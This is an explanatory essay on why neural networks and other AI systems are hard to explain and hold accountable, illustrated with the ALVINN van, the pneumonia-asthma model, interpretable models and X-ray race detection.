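# Why advanced AI systems are hard to make transparent and accountable, even for those who run them

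## What the black-box problem is

The black-box problem in artificial intelligence is the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a particular output. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. For example, a bank can see the loan application that went into a scoring program and the refusal that came out, but may be unable to tell the applicant what led to the refusal. The problem can affect outsiders, the *operator* (the person or organisation that puts a system to use) and the *developer* (the organisation that trained it). Even a company that is both operator and developer may be unable to explain decisions for which it is responsible.

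Two magazine articles brought the black-box problem to a wide public. Davide Castelvecchi, a reporter at Nature, published one there in October 2016, and it is also available in full in Scientific American as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*. The Economist published the other in 2018. Castelvecchi wrote mainly about neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. The problem begins with how developers make them.

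### How training spreads what a network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A typical unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and one extra number of its own, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The weights and extra numbers are the network's parameters, and no programmer writes them. They usually start random. The developer feeds in an example with a known answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller. The developer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next example.

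A network that predicts whether a staircase lamp is lit can be small enough to follow by hand. The lamp has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top, and it is lit when exactly one of them is up. The network can have two inputs (1 for a switch that is up, 0 for down), two units in the middle and one output unit that only adds. Its nine parameters are four weights into the middle units, two weights out of them, and an extra number for each of the three units.

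In network A, the first unit computes max(0, bottom + top), the second computes max(0, bottom + top − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. In network B, the first unit computes max(0, bottom − top), the second computes max(0, top − bottom), and the output is their sum.

| Switches up | A: first unit | A: second unit | A: output | B: first unit | B: second unit | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
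| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks produce the same outputs in different ways, so somebody who saw only the outputs could not tell A from B. Looking at a single weight would reveal almost nothing either, because neither network stores the rule "exactly one switch" in any one place. In A, one unit counts the raised switches, the other responds only when both are up, and the rule results from subtracting the second unit's contribution from the first's.

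Training makes this worse. Suppose network A has one wrong number, −1.5 where the −2 should be. With both switches up, the output is then 0.5 when it should be 0. A training step on this error changes all nine parameters, not just the faulty one. If each parameter moves by one hundredth of the rate at which it affects the squared error, the −1.5 becomes −1.51, and the eight numbers that were already right shift too, some of them further. The output for two raised switches improves from 0.5 to about 0.34, but the output for one raised switch falls from the correct value of 1 to about 0.91, which later steps have to correct. After thousands of such steps, many examples have influenced each number.

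A patient reader can still work out the rule with nine parameters, but models quickly become too large for this. A network that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image to a single layer of 1,000 units already needs ten million weights. Size can also make a model too hard to follow even when each step is simple. *HART*, a risk model for police use, consists of many hundreds of decision trees, which are branching series of simple questions. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) puts the total at nearly 4.5 million interdependent decision points and calls it unfeasible for a person to search them for an explanation. Just reading them at one per second, without a break, would take about 52 days.

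Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compared networks with human memory, telling Castelvecchi that the first digit of a phone number probably sits in a bunch of synapses, near the other digits, but that no well-defined string of bits encodes it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, said that the people who build networks are "no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Michael Tyka, a programmer and biophysicist at Google, said that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us". Those remarks are ten years old, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) still holds that neither users nor developers have a reliable method for seeing how a large network gets from a given input to its output.

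### Transparency, explanation and accountability

Transparency means that information is available about how a developer made a system, how it works and how an operator uses it. An explanation is narrower and covers only why one decision came out as it did. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify a decision and can face consequences for it. This duty holds even when that person has no good explanation, which puts the people in charge of black boxes in a difficult position.

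In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions for government. Transparency lets citizens and their representatives inspect the basis on which officials use their power. Explainability gives the affected person something to contest. Accountability means that somebody is answerable for the act. They give the example of a hand-written computer rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months.

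Transparency, explanation and accountability can each exist without the others. One benefits office might publish the rule it uses to decide claims in full, but refuse applicants without giving reasons and allow no appeal. It is transparent, but it neither explains its decisions nor answers for them. A second office might keep its program secret and answer to nobody, but tell an applicant in its refusal letter that she had been out of work for too long, which gives her an explanation. A third might have bought its program from a supplier and be unable to say what rule the program applies. It publishes nothing and gives no reasons, but a tribunal can summon its director, reverse the refusal and order compensation, so the office is still accountable.

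Rystrøm and colleagues also use the six-month rule to show that a rule anyone can read may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave, because the harm comes from how the rule applies to real people's records. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* notes that even experts may be unable to predict a program's behaviour from its source code. It describes software checks and cryptographic techniques that instead verify whether a decision meets stated policy goals. An auditor could then hold an agency to its policy without following every step of the program, but the checks would cover only the goals that someone thought to write down.

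### Where opacity comes from

Discussions of why these systems are opaque usually start with Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out the three sources of opacity Burrell identified. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state hides a system's workings to protect itself, which also makes deception possible. The second is a lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code is specialist work. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of these systems, which optimise over a huge number of dimensions at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning.

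Each cause of opacity needs a different remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell and builds on. A court order can end secrecy, but it can't fix the mismatch between how the system computes and how people reason, because a judge given ten million weights still can't tell how the system works. Training staff or hiring an engineer helps with missing skill but doesn't end secrecy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* presents explanation tools built into a system as a promising remedy for both missing skill and the mismatch, but a less promising one for secrecy, which is hard to remove and which some parties want to keep. That seems right for missing skill. Whether the tools help with the mismatch depends on whether their explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they match what actually produced the output, and a tool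 can easily produce an explanation that only sounds plausible.

An operator can face all of these obstacles at once. A town council that buys a model may find that the supplier will not disclose its design, that nobody on the council's staff could read the design anyway, and that even the supplier's engineers cannot trace a given decision. A developer that runs its own model has access to the design and staff who can read it, but it still faces the mismatch, which is why the hardest cases are often inside AI companies.

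Later papers classify opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates accidental opacity, caused by avoidable problems such as poor documentation or institutional secrecy, from opacity inherent in complex models. It argues that institutions should reduce the first kind but can only manage the second. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces "shallow" opacity to power, "standard" opacity to the method of processing, and "deep" opacity to the information in the data and how well it holds up under new methods or additional data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds sources outside Burrell's scheme, including strategic behaviour by the system being governed. Burrell's division is still the most useful for an operator because it points to what the operator could do next.

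Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque *in practice* from systems that are opaque *in principle*. A system is opaque in practice if a person could understand it but the people concerned lack the skill or the time. It may have too many connections for even a fully competent engineer to examine, and a developer that retrains its model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone finishes a review. A system is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, perhaps because nobody can identify what the layers of a network mean, or because the system rewrites its own program while it runs. Wood and Rebera believe that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

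*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a mechanism behind the stronger claim. The steps inside a network interact, so nobody can separate the effect of one input from the effects of the rest. The staircase lamp is a simple example. Raising the top switch turns the lamp on if the bottom switch is down and off if the bottom switch is up, so there is no single right answer to how much the top switch contributed on its own. A person can describe how two switches interact, but with thousands of inputs the description becomes as unwieldy as the network.

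Still, "in principle" is a strong phrase for what often describes only current knowledge. One of the grounds Wood and Rebera list is that people may not *yet* know the mathematics governing a system, and that can change. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* separates the opacity of inference (why this input leads to that output) from the opacity of training (how the process arrived at these parameters). It also grants that in one sense such networks are not opaque at all, because anyone can inspect every multiplication.

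The philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity gives organisations a more useful test. As the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases it, a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey the steps from input to output in time to act. Opacity is then usually a matter of weighing the quality of the output against the effort needed to check it. An operator who accepts a black box has made a choice, and someone can be asked to defend that choice even if nobody can explain the individual output.

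The operator also cannot simply ask the model how it works. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to large language models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and notes that the model itself lacks clear access to its underlying machinery. The post also expects organisations to redesign their work around such models, displacing steps that someone could previously inspect. If that is right, the organisation's own work can become opaque too.

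### What the two articles argued

Castelvecchi's article opens with a self-steering van that swerved at a bridge in 1991. It argues that the problem had since become harder and more urgent, because networks had grown enormously and were moving into science, medicine and commerce. Researchers were responding with methods resembling neuroscience. Andrea Vedaldi's group at Oxford in effect ran trained networks backwards to reconstruct the images that would produce a given internal response. Tyka and others at Google altered pictures to strengthen the response of one chosen unit. When they chose a unit that responded to birds, their alterations filled a beach scene with birds.

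In 2014 Clune's team found images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that networks classify as familiar objects. Networks classified wiggly lines as a starfish, for instance, and black and yellow stripes as a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks trained on different data. A network can therefore do well on ordinary photographs while relying on features that no person would use, and its test score does not reveal this.

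Such findings led Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge to favor other methods wherever people need to understand the answer. His program, Automatic Statistician, looks for trends and anomalies in data and writes out its reasoning. Hod Lipson, a roboticist, and Michael Schmidt had built another program, Eureqa. It starts with random combinations of mathematical pieces such as plus, minus and sine, and alters them until a formula fits the data. It arrived at Newton's laws from data on the motion of pendulums. Lipson counted about a dozen parameters in a typical Eureqa model, compared with millions in a neural network.

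Other researchers told Castelvecchi that such methods complement deep learning but cannot replace it. They work well for problems that somebody has already described as a set of abstract facts, but less well for perception, where the facts must be extracted from raw pixels or sound. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician in Paris, argued that some phenomena may have no short description and that "there are things we cannot verbalize". Doctors give reasons for a diagnosis, Mallat said, but it takes 20 years to train a good doctor because the information is not in books. This argument is convincing for perception, but it is a weaker reason for accepting black boxes in general, because nobody can tell in advance which problems lack a short description, and an operator who never tries a simple model will not find out.

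Castelvecchi also reported why institutions cannot leave the black-box problem to scientists. In many countries, banks must tell applicants why they were rejected. Ellie Dobson of the data firm Arundo Analytics said that if something went wrong in setting British interest rates, the Bank of England could not plead that "the black box made me do it".

The Economist's article focused on the concern that people will have little reason to trust AI systems that cannot explain themselves. It covered work on the problem, including Anupam Datta's tests of which inputs drive a decision and programs that describe birds and game moves in words. It also quoted Williams on criminal intent. Many crimes require proof of what the accused meant or knew. When the harmful act is a program's output, and the company behind the program cannot explain why it occurred, a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who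 had the required intent or knowledge.

Civil claims do not usually require proof of a guilty mind, but opacity makes them hard to prove too. A victim normally has to show that a fault or defect caused the harm, and according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), opacity is likely to remain among the most serious obstacles to doing so. Transparency duties make this easier, but explanations produced after the fact may not be enough, because an approximate account of a model is poor evidence of what it did.

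### The double-standard debate

Baldi thought much of this worry was misplaced. He told Castelvecchi that scientists all have a black box in their heads and that "you trust your brain all the time" without any idea how it works. On this view, a good record is enough reason to trust either a brain or a network.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People justify their actions by referring to beliefs, aims and reasons, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, and nobody expects them to describe their neurons. In their view, algorithms should give explanations of the same kind, and regulators who demand the "architectural innards" of a system may be setting the bar higher than is necessary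 or helpful. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly observes that nobody finds it scandalous when a hiring committee tells a candidate that the references were unconvincing or the experience was lacking.

There is good evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and co-workers, which Peters describes, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. According to work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, reported in Young (2022), algorithms still attract more suspicion than judges or recruiters do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

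Human reasons may be poor reports of what went on in the head, but they also serve a social purpose. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, argue that humans evolved reasoning to justify themselves, which protects their reputation as reliable partners, and to persuade listeners who do not simply take their word. People are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more demanding when they judge the reasons of others. This supports Zerilli and colleagues on the accuracy of human reasons. It also suggests that people do more than report causes when they give reasons, because they expose themselves to challenge and put their reputation at stake.

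Peters replies on similar grounds, arguing that someone who gives a reason tends to be bound by it afterwards. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires another with even less will face criticism, and most people adjust their conduct to avoid that. Consistent with this, when participants in follow-up experiments chose again between the same two faces, they kept picking the one they had defended rather than the one they had originally preferred. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people who unknowingly argued for a political view opposite to their own still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

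A separate program that explains a black box does not shape the black box's later decisions in this way. Peters imagines a model that relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, and an explanation tool that reports age instead because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer catches the error, whereas a judge who cited age would at least tend to rely on age in later cases. Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, and knows of no experiment that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. This reply concerns future decisions, so it does little for a person whom the judge has already sentenced for a reason other than the one given. It also assumes that an AI system's explanation cannot affect its decision, which is less clearly true of language models that write out their reasoning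 before they answer.

An essay in Scientific American makes the related argument that ethical norms and other people's perceptions shape human rationalisations, which supports trust, whereas an AI system does not adjust to how others see it. This is too simple, because developers retrain models after complaints. Since the developer makes the adjustment, the developer has to be open to challenge.

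Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles the matter. Hill argues that we can tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and reasonably safe. AI systems change fast, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes. Some of Hill's examples are remote, such as a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. A more familiar one is racism, which will continue in predictable ways among people, but which a model may express in new ways and hide better. Clune's striped school bus supports Hill's argument, since no human driver makes that mistake. However, networks with different training made the same error, which suggests that their failures are not quite as diverse as Hill supposes.

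Another approach is to drop the comparison and ask what the affected person needs. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* grounds the demand for transparency in personal autonomy, which an opaque procedure can threaten whether a committee or a computer carries it out, so the same standard applies to both. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would replace transparency with *justifiability*: the system should help people understand why its decision is correct, regardless of how it reached that decision internally. For many decisions, that is what the applicant or patient wants to know. But someone must be able to judge whether the decision is correct without relying on the system. Doctors would have no basis for doing so with Vedaldi's imagined mammogram network, which flags tissue that looks healthy to all of them.

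## A self-steering van and a pneumonia model that learned the wrong cue

A black box can give correct answers for a long time while relying on the wrong evidence. Developers call such evidence a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the designers wanted the model to use. Two well-known cases from the 1990s involve networks that are tiny by current standards. The developer of a self-steering van found its shortcut after a near-crash, while researchers working on a pneumonia model found one before any patient was harmed.

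### The van that followed the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a computer to steer by having it copy a human driver. According to Castelvecchi's article in Scientific American, Pomerleau would train the system for a few minutes and then let it drive on its own. This went well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

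The system was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that steered a modified Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour. Castelvecchi's article describes the vehicle as a Humvee, perhaps because the university was building a faster vehicle at about that time. A camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, supplied 960 inputs. Each input fed all five units in the middle layer, and each of those fed all 30 output units, for a total of 4,950 connection weights. The output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

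In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) had trained an earlier version on simulated roads, with a laser range finder as well as a camera. He later replaced the simulations with real driving. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer paired each camera image with the driver's steering direction and adjusted the network's weights to reproduce it. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so these images alone would never show the network how to recover from a mistake. So Pomerleau's program made copies of each image, shifted to the left and right in seven steps of 25 centimetres each way, and corrected the steering direction for each copy. Five minutes of driving was then enough to train a network for a new road.

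The shifted copies varied the van's position, but all showed the same roadside. If grass bordered the whole training route, the edge of the grass indicated the road's direction as reliably as the road itself did, and nothing in the training discouraged the network from using the grass, which stopped at the bridge.

Pomerleau examined the networks' weights as pictures. For a network trained on a two-lane highway, the pictures showed diagonal bands that matched the yellow centre line and the white edge line. In networks for single-lane roads, Pomerleau found detectors for road edges and for road-shaped areas of similar brightness. These pictures are informative, but the edge of the road and the edge of the grass fall on the same pixels, so a picture of an edge detector is consistent with the network using either one. Pomerleau discovered the problem only after extensively testing how the network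 responded to different images. In such tests, the developer changes something in the image and checks whether the steering changes, without examining the weights. The tests can separate two cues that always occur together on the road, but only if the developer thinks to separate them.

Most self-driving systems of the time avoided this difficulty because programmers chose the cues. One, built by Dickmanns, drove at up to 60 miles per hour on the German autobahn by tracking features such as painted lines. Its designers knew what it was following, but it could drive only on highways. ALVINN learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway without anyone choosing its cues, so nobody knew it was relying on the grass.

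### Why asthma looked protective

A few years later, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon were trying to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, including age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. Some facts went into the neural network both as a number and as a category, so it had 63 inputs. It also had eight units in the middle and about 600 weights.

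Overall accuracy is a poor guide for this decision. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes work on one of the eight methods, a program that learns if-then rules. The doctors involved wanted about 99% of the patients it labelled low-risk to survive. A version that met this standard was correct for only 45% of all patients, because it labelled so many survivors high-risk. A version that labelled almost everyone low-risk was correct for 90%, but would have sent hundreds of dying patients home.

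Cooper and colleagues therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Whether they took the safest 10% or the safest 60%, the death rates in the models' groups stayed within one percentage point of each other. They also compared other models with *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. They estimated that showing a reliable difference would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than 2.5 million for one comparison.

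The network did better on a measure called AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's best networks reached 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, the lead was only about 0.02. AUC also depends on how well a model ranks the sickest patients against each other, which makes little difference to who is sent home.

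Even so, the team decided that the network was too risky to use on patients, because the rule-learning program had produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The 1990s papers do not print this rule, but Rich Caruana, who worked on the 1997 study, recounts the episode in the 2015 paper. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that sent asthma patients home because of this pattern would take away the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

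Cooper and colleagues already knew that their data had this kind of weakness. All the records came from hospital patients, so the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give better data, but it would be unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill people who would have fared better in hospital.

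Nobody observed the asthma error in the network, but the team reasonably inferred it because logistic regression had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew how to fix this error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, whom the network might rate low-risk and recommend sending home if they too had received aggressive treatment. The team went ahead with logistic regression, where they could see that the weight on asthma had the wrong sign and change it.

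A better test score would not have shown that the model was safe. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so relying on asthma improved the score. In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### A model that a doctor can correct

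Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. In logistic regression, each input has a single weight, so ten extra years of age add the same amount to the risk score at 30 as at 70. A GAM replaces the weight with a curve, which can be flat up to 50 and then climb. The team's extended version, GA2M, also includes selected pairs of inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is:

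log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the patient's value for input j, and fⱼ is the curve for that input. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map showing the extra effect of inputs i and j together. The training program first fits the single curves, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can read the whole model as 56 graphs.

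A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. In the fitted model, being 86 adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma graph subtracts 0.4 (an invented figure), the predicted risk falls to 22%. A doctor who sees that this graph wrongly lowers the risk can delete it, which returns the risk to 30%, or redraw it so that asthma adds 0.4, which raises the risk to 39%. Neither change affects the other graphs.

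The right size for the correction is harder to know because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. The doctor has to estimate it from other knowledge. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could also backfire, because the curves for related inputs such as wheezing might pick up part of the same misleading effect.

The readable model predicted pneumonia deaths better than the black boxes it was compared with, and it almost matched the best of them at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees.

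| Method | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network. With a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, the 1990s network would score about 0.86, roughly the same as GA2M.

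The graphs also revealed problems that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had such an odd shape that the researchers checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, because the database used zero for any value that was normal or missing.

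### What the two discoveries could miss

The grass and the asthma history were both good predictors in the data, so testing on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Relying on them became dangerous only when conditions changed, on a road without a verge or for a patient not given intensive care. People recognised each cue as wrong because they knew something that was not in the data.

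Luck played a part in both discoveries. Pomerleau investigated because the route happened to include a bridge, and the pneumonia team had a warning only because they were testing a rule-learning program alongside the network. Neither method could rule out other wrong cues. Pomerleau's network, for example, might also have depended on something that none of the test images varied.

Reading a model has a different weakness. A doctor will notice a graph that contradicts medical knowledge but may accept a wrong one that looks plausible. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, but they also warn that details like this may come from chance or from other variables. A model can also be too large to read in full. Their readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three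 patients they show only the six that add most to the risk. An error that affects a small group could easily be missed.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Many developers accept these dangers because they expect a black box to be more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this expectation is often mistaken, and that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, whose form lets people see how they work. Rudin also argues that adding a separate explanation to a black box is no substitute, because the explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary.

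Rudin says the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth when the data are tables of meaningful facts. COMPAS, for example, is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. But we can learn little about neural networks from this result. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

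A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted defaults just as well, and an additive model won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

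Rudin explains such ties by arguing that a limited dataset usually allows many different models, which Rudin calls the *Rashomon set*, to perform almost equally well. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. That makes such a model worth looking for, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin's view on tabular data. Several use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern generalized additive model developed at Microsoft Research. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular black boxes that combine many decision trees, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. The EBM's lead came from 16 artificial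 datasets, and the averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by only about 0.001 on the 24 real ones.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a similar tie. The EBM scored 0.843 and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, scored 0.844. The EBM took a tenth of a second to process 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. The pretrained models' predictions correlated with the EBM's at only 0.83, which fits Rudin's idea that different models can be equally accurate. The choice between two such models can therefore change an individual's result.

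The simplest models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) tests models on several datasets and scores them from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and a decision tree 0.932, compared with 0.974 for XGBoost. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224, the decision tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came close to XGBoost on both, with 0.955 and 0.634, but fell further behind on a third. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) similarly reports that an additive version of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, is about as accurate on data in tables as the ordinary version. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for flexible models such as the EBM, but an organisation that insists on a rule list short enough to memorise may lose a lot of accuracy.

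Interpretable models can also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work and argues that it is small compared with the harm from a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom.

These comparisons all use tables, where each column already means something. But the pixels in Pomerleau's road images for ALVINN have no fixed meaning, since a pixel that shows grass in one image shows tarmac in the next. An additive model of these images would have 960 curves, each showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the steering. Anyone could read the curves, but they would be almost useless, and adding terms for a few pairs of pixels would not help much. This supports the researchers who told Castelvecchi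 that transparent methods are weaker at perception.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples from its training. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in its training images. According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. If ALVINN had worked this way, its developers might have seen that it was matching patches of grass and found the problem before the van reached the bridge. But ordinary network layers still determine which patches count as similar, so part of the black box remains. It is also unclear how well the method would work beyond tasks like identifying birds. The case for interpretable models is weaker still in language, where the leading systems for writing and translation are all large neural networks and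 no interpretable model performs nearly as well.

Rudin suggests a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which an organisation would have to prove that no such model exists. That would be nearly impossible, because failing to find a model does not prove that there is none. Rudin also makes a milder, more practical proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or a city buying a risk model could demand this without waiting for a law, or choose an interpretable model from the start, as Amsterdam did for detecting welfare fraud. For X-ray models, which can detect even a patient's race, there may be no equally accurate interpretable model.

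## X-ray models that detect a patient's race

In Castelvecchi's 2016 article in Scientific American, Andrea Vedaldi imagined a network trained on old mammograms, each labelled to show whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network gives a high risk score to a woman whose breast tissue looks healthy, perhaps because it has detected a real warning sign that doctors don't know about. Women with a gene variant known to raise the risk already find it hard to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy. Vedaldi thought the choice could be even harder if nobody could tell the woman what her risk factor was, however accurate the network's predictions.

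Six years later, researchers reported a real case of networks detecting the patient's race, rather than a sign of disease, in medical images. Experts could not see race in those images.

### What the race-detection study ruled out

Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this on about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race as Black, Asian or White. On new images from the same collection, the AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. It stayed above 0.95 when they tested a network on a collection it had not been trained on. Networks also detected race in chest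 CT scans, neck X-rays and, less reliably, mammograms, where the AUC was 0.81.

The team then looked for the cue by trying to predict race from each suspected cue alone, and for some cues they also checked whether the network could still predict race without it.

| Suspected cue | What the researchers did | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predicted race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predicted race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
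| Disease | Tested the network on X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Breast density | Predicted race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predicted race from both | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Removed the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Predicted race from all of them together | 0.65 at most |

The researchers also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and blurs fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The network kept working under either filter until the images were severely degraded. With strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network could still detect race. Its predictions were better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers divided each image into nine squares, no single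 square was essential, and the network often did almost as well with one square as with the whole image.

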